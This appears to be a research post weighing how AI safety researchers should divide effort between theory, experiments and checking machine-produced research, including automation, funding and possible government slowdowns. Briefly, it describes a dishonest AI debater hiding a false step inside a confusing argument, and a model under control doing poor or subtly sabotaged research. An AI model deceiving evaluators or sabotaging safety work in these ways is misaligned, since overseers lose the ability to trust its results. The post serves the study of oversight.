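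Finally, experiments still need people. The agents in the Kirgis study failed at choosing good tests and noticing when a plan wasn't working. Experienced experimenters are good at both, so they may be more useful directing agents than retraining as theorists.

### Should people check the machines?

Automating research strengthens the case for working on better checks. Suppose a study takes 80 hours to run and 20 hours to check. Halving the checking time today would cut the total from 100 hours to 90 and raise the field's output by 11%. Once machines can run the study at negligible cost, only checking takes up people's time, so halving it would double the field's output.

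People could start with simple questions about how to present machine research to a reviewer. Shah and Farquhar report that people judged factual claims much better when they could see evidence that an AI had gathered. Also showing them the AI's reasoning and confidence could make them trust it too much and judge less accurately.

Checking machine research also needs theory. In a debate between two AIs, a dishonest debater can split an easy question into so many hard ones that its opponent can't find the false step. Researchers at Google DeepMind proposed a protocol in which the opponent estimates how likely each claim is to be true. The dishonest debater then has to name a wrong estimate, but its own argument is too confusing for it to find one. Theorists who work on such protocols are helping to check machine research, so moving to theory can also be a way to work on checks.

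AI companies will pay for some of this research anyway, because they need to know whether agents have done their coding correctly. Funders should concentrate on checks with less commercial value, especially checking whether many safety results share an error and whether a result from today's models applies to later ones.

### How much effort should go into automation itself?

Carlsmith thinks the field should try extremely hard to automate alignment research. Google DeepMind's plan, by Shah and colleagues, puts less emphasis on automation. They expect AI eventually to do the vast majority of the thinking for safety work, but their approach is "not primarily targeted" at building an AI that does safety research. Developers could adapt it for that purpose. They think AI will probably speed up safety and capabilities research at similar rates for now, because the two share many tasks, such as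 writing code and building datasets. If capabilities research later pulls ahead, they would consider investing more in automating safety work.

As with Elicit, speeding up both kinds of research equally wouldn't put safety work ahead, so methods for checking alignment research are a better use of scarce safety money. However, the *Google Deepmind* entry in Arb Research's review lists an engineering team for automated alignment research.

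As the field uses more automated researchers, it can rely less on control methods alone. Shah and colleagues point out that an aligned model would do its best to align its successor, while control methods only aim to stop a misaligned model from causing severe harm. A model under control could still do poor research or subtly sabotage it.

### If governments slow AI down

About 1,300 employees of AI companies have signed a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development. A negotiated slowdown would give safety researchers more time, which would help theory most. In the deadline example, suppose the short deadline has a 70% chance, and an agreement that would extend it from three years to twelve has a one-in-three chance. The chance of the short deadline then falls to 47%, and theory rises from 0.09 to 0.16, just ahead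 of experiments.

A brief pause would do much less, since five years is still too short for a theory that needs twelve. The effect also depends on what the agreement restricts. If it stopped companies from training more capable models, most experimenters could carry on with existing ones. But Google DeepMind's interpretability team prefers to leave some problems until better models arrive, and only theorists could make much progress on those during a freeze. If the agreement restricted automated research instead, it would also slow safety work unless governments made an exception, which would be hard to enforce because safety and capabilities research share so many tasks.

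The same pause could be worth far more later. A year's delay now gives the field about 600 researcher-years. If machines one day do ten times as much safety research as today's staff, a year's delay then would give the field the equivalent of 6,000, provided people can check the results. Waiting to pause is risky, though, because the machines may already be dangerous by then. Carlsmith considers it extremely dangerous to rush through automated alignment research while AI progress is exploding, so he wants extra time even if the automation works.

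Carlsmith doubts that governments will agree to a long pause, so it would be unwise to plan a portfolio around one. But he expects empirical work to produce evidence of danger that could persuade governments to act, in which case the experiments would give theorists more time.
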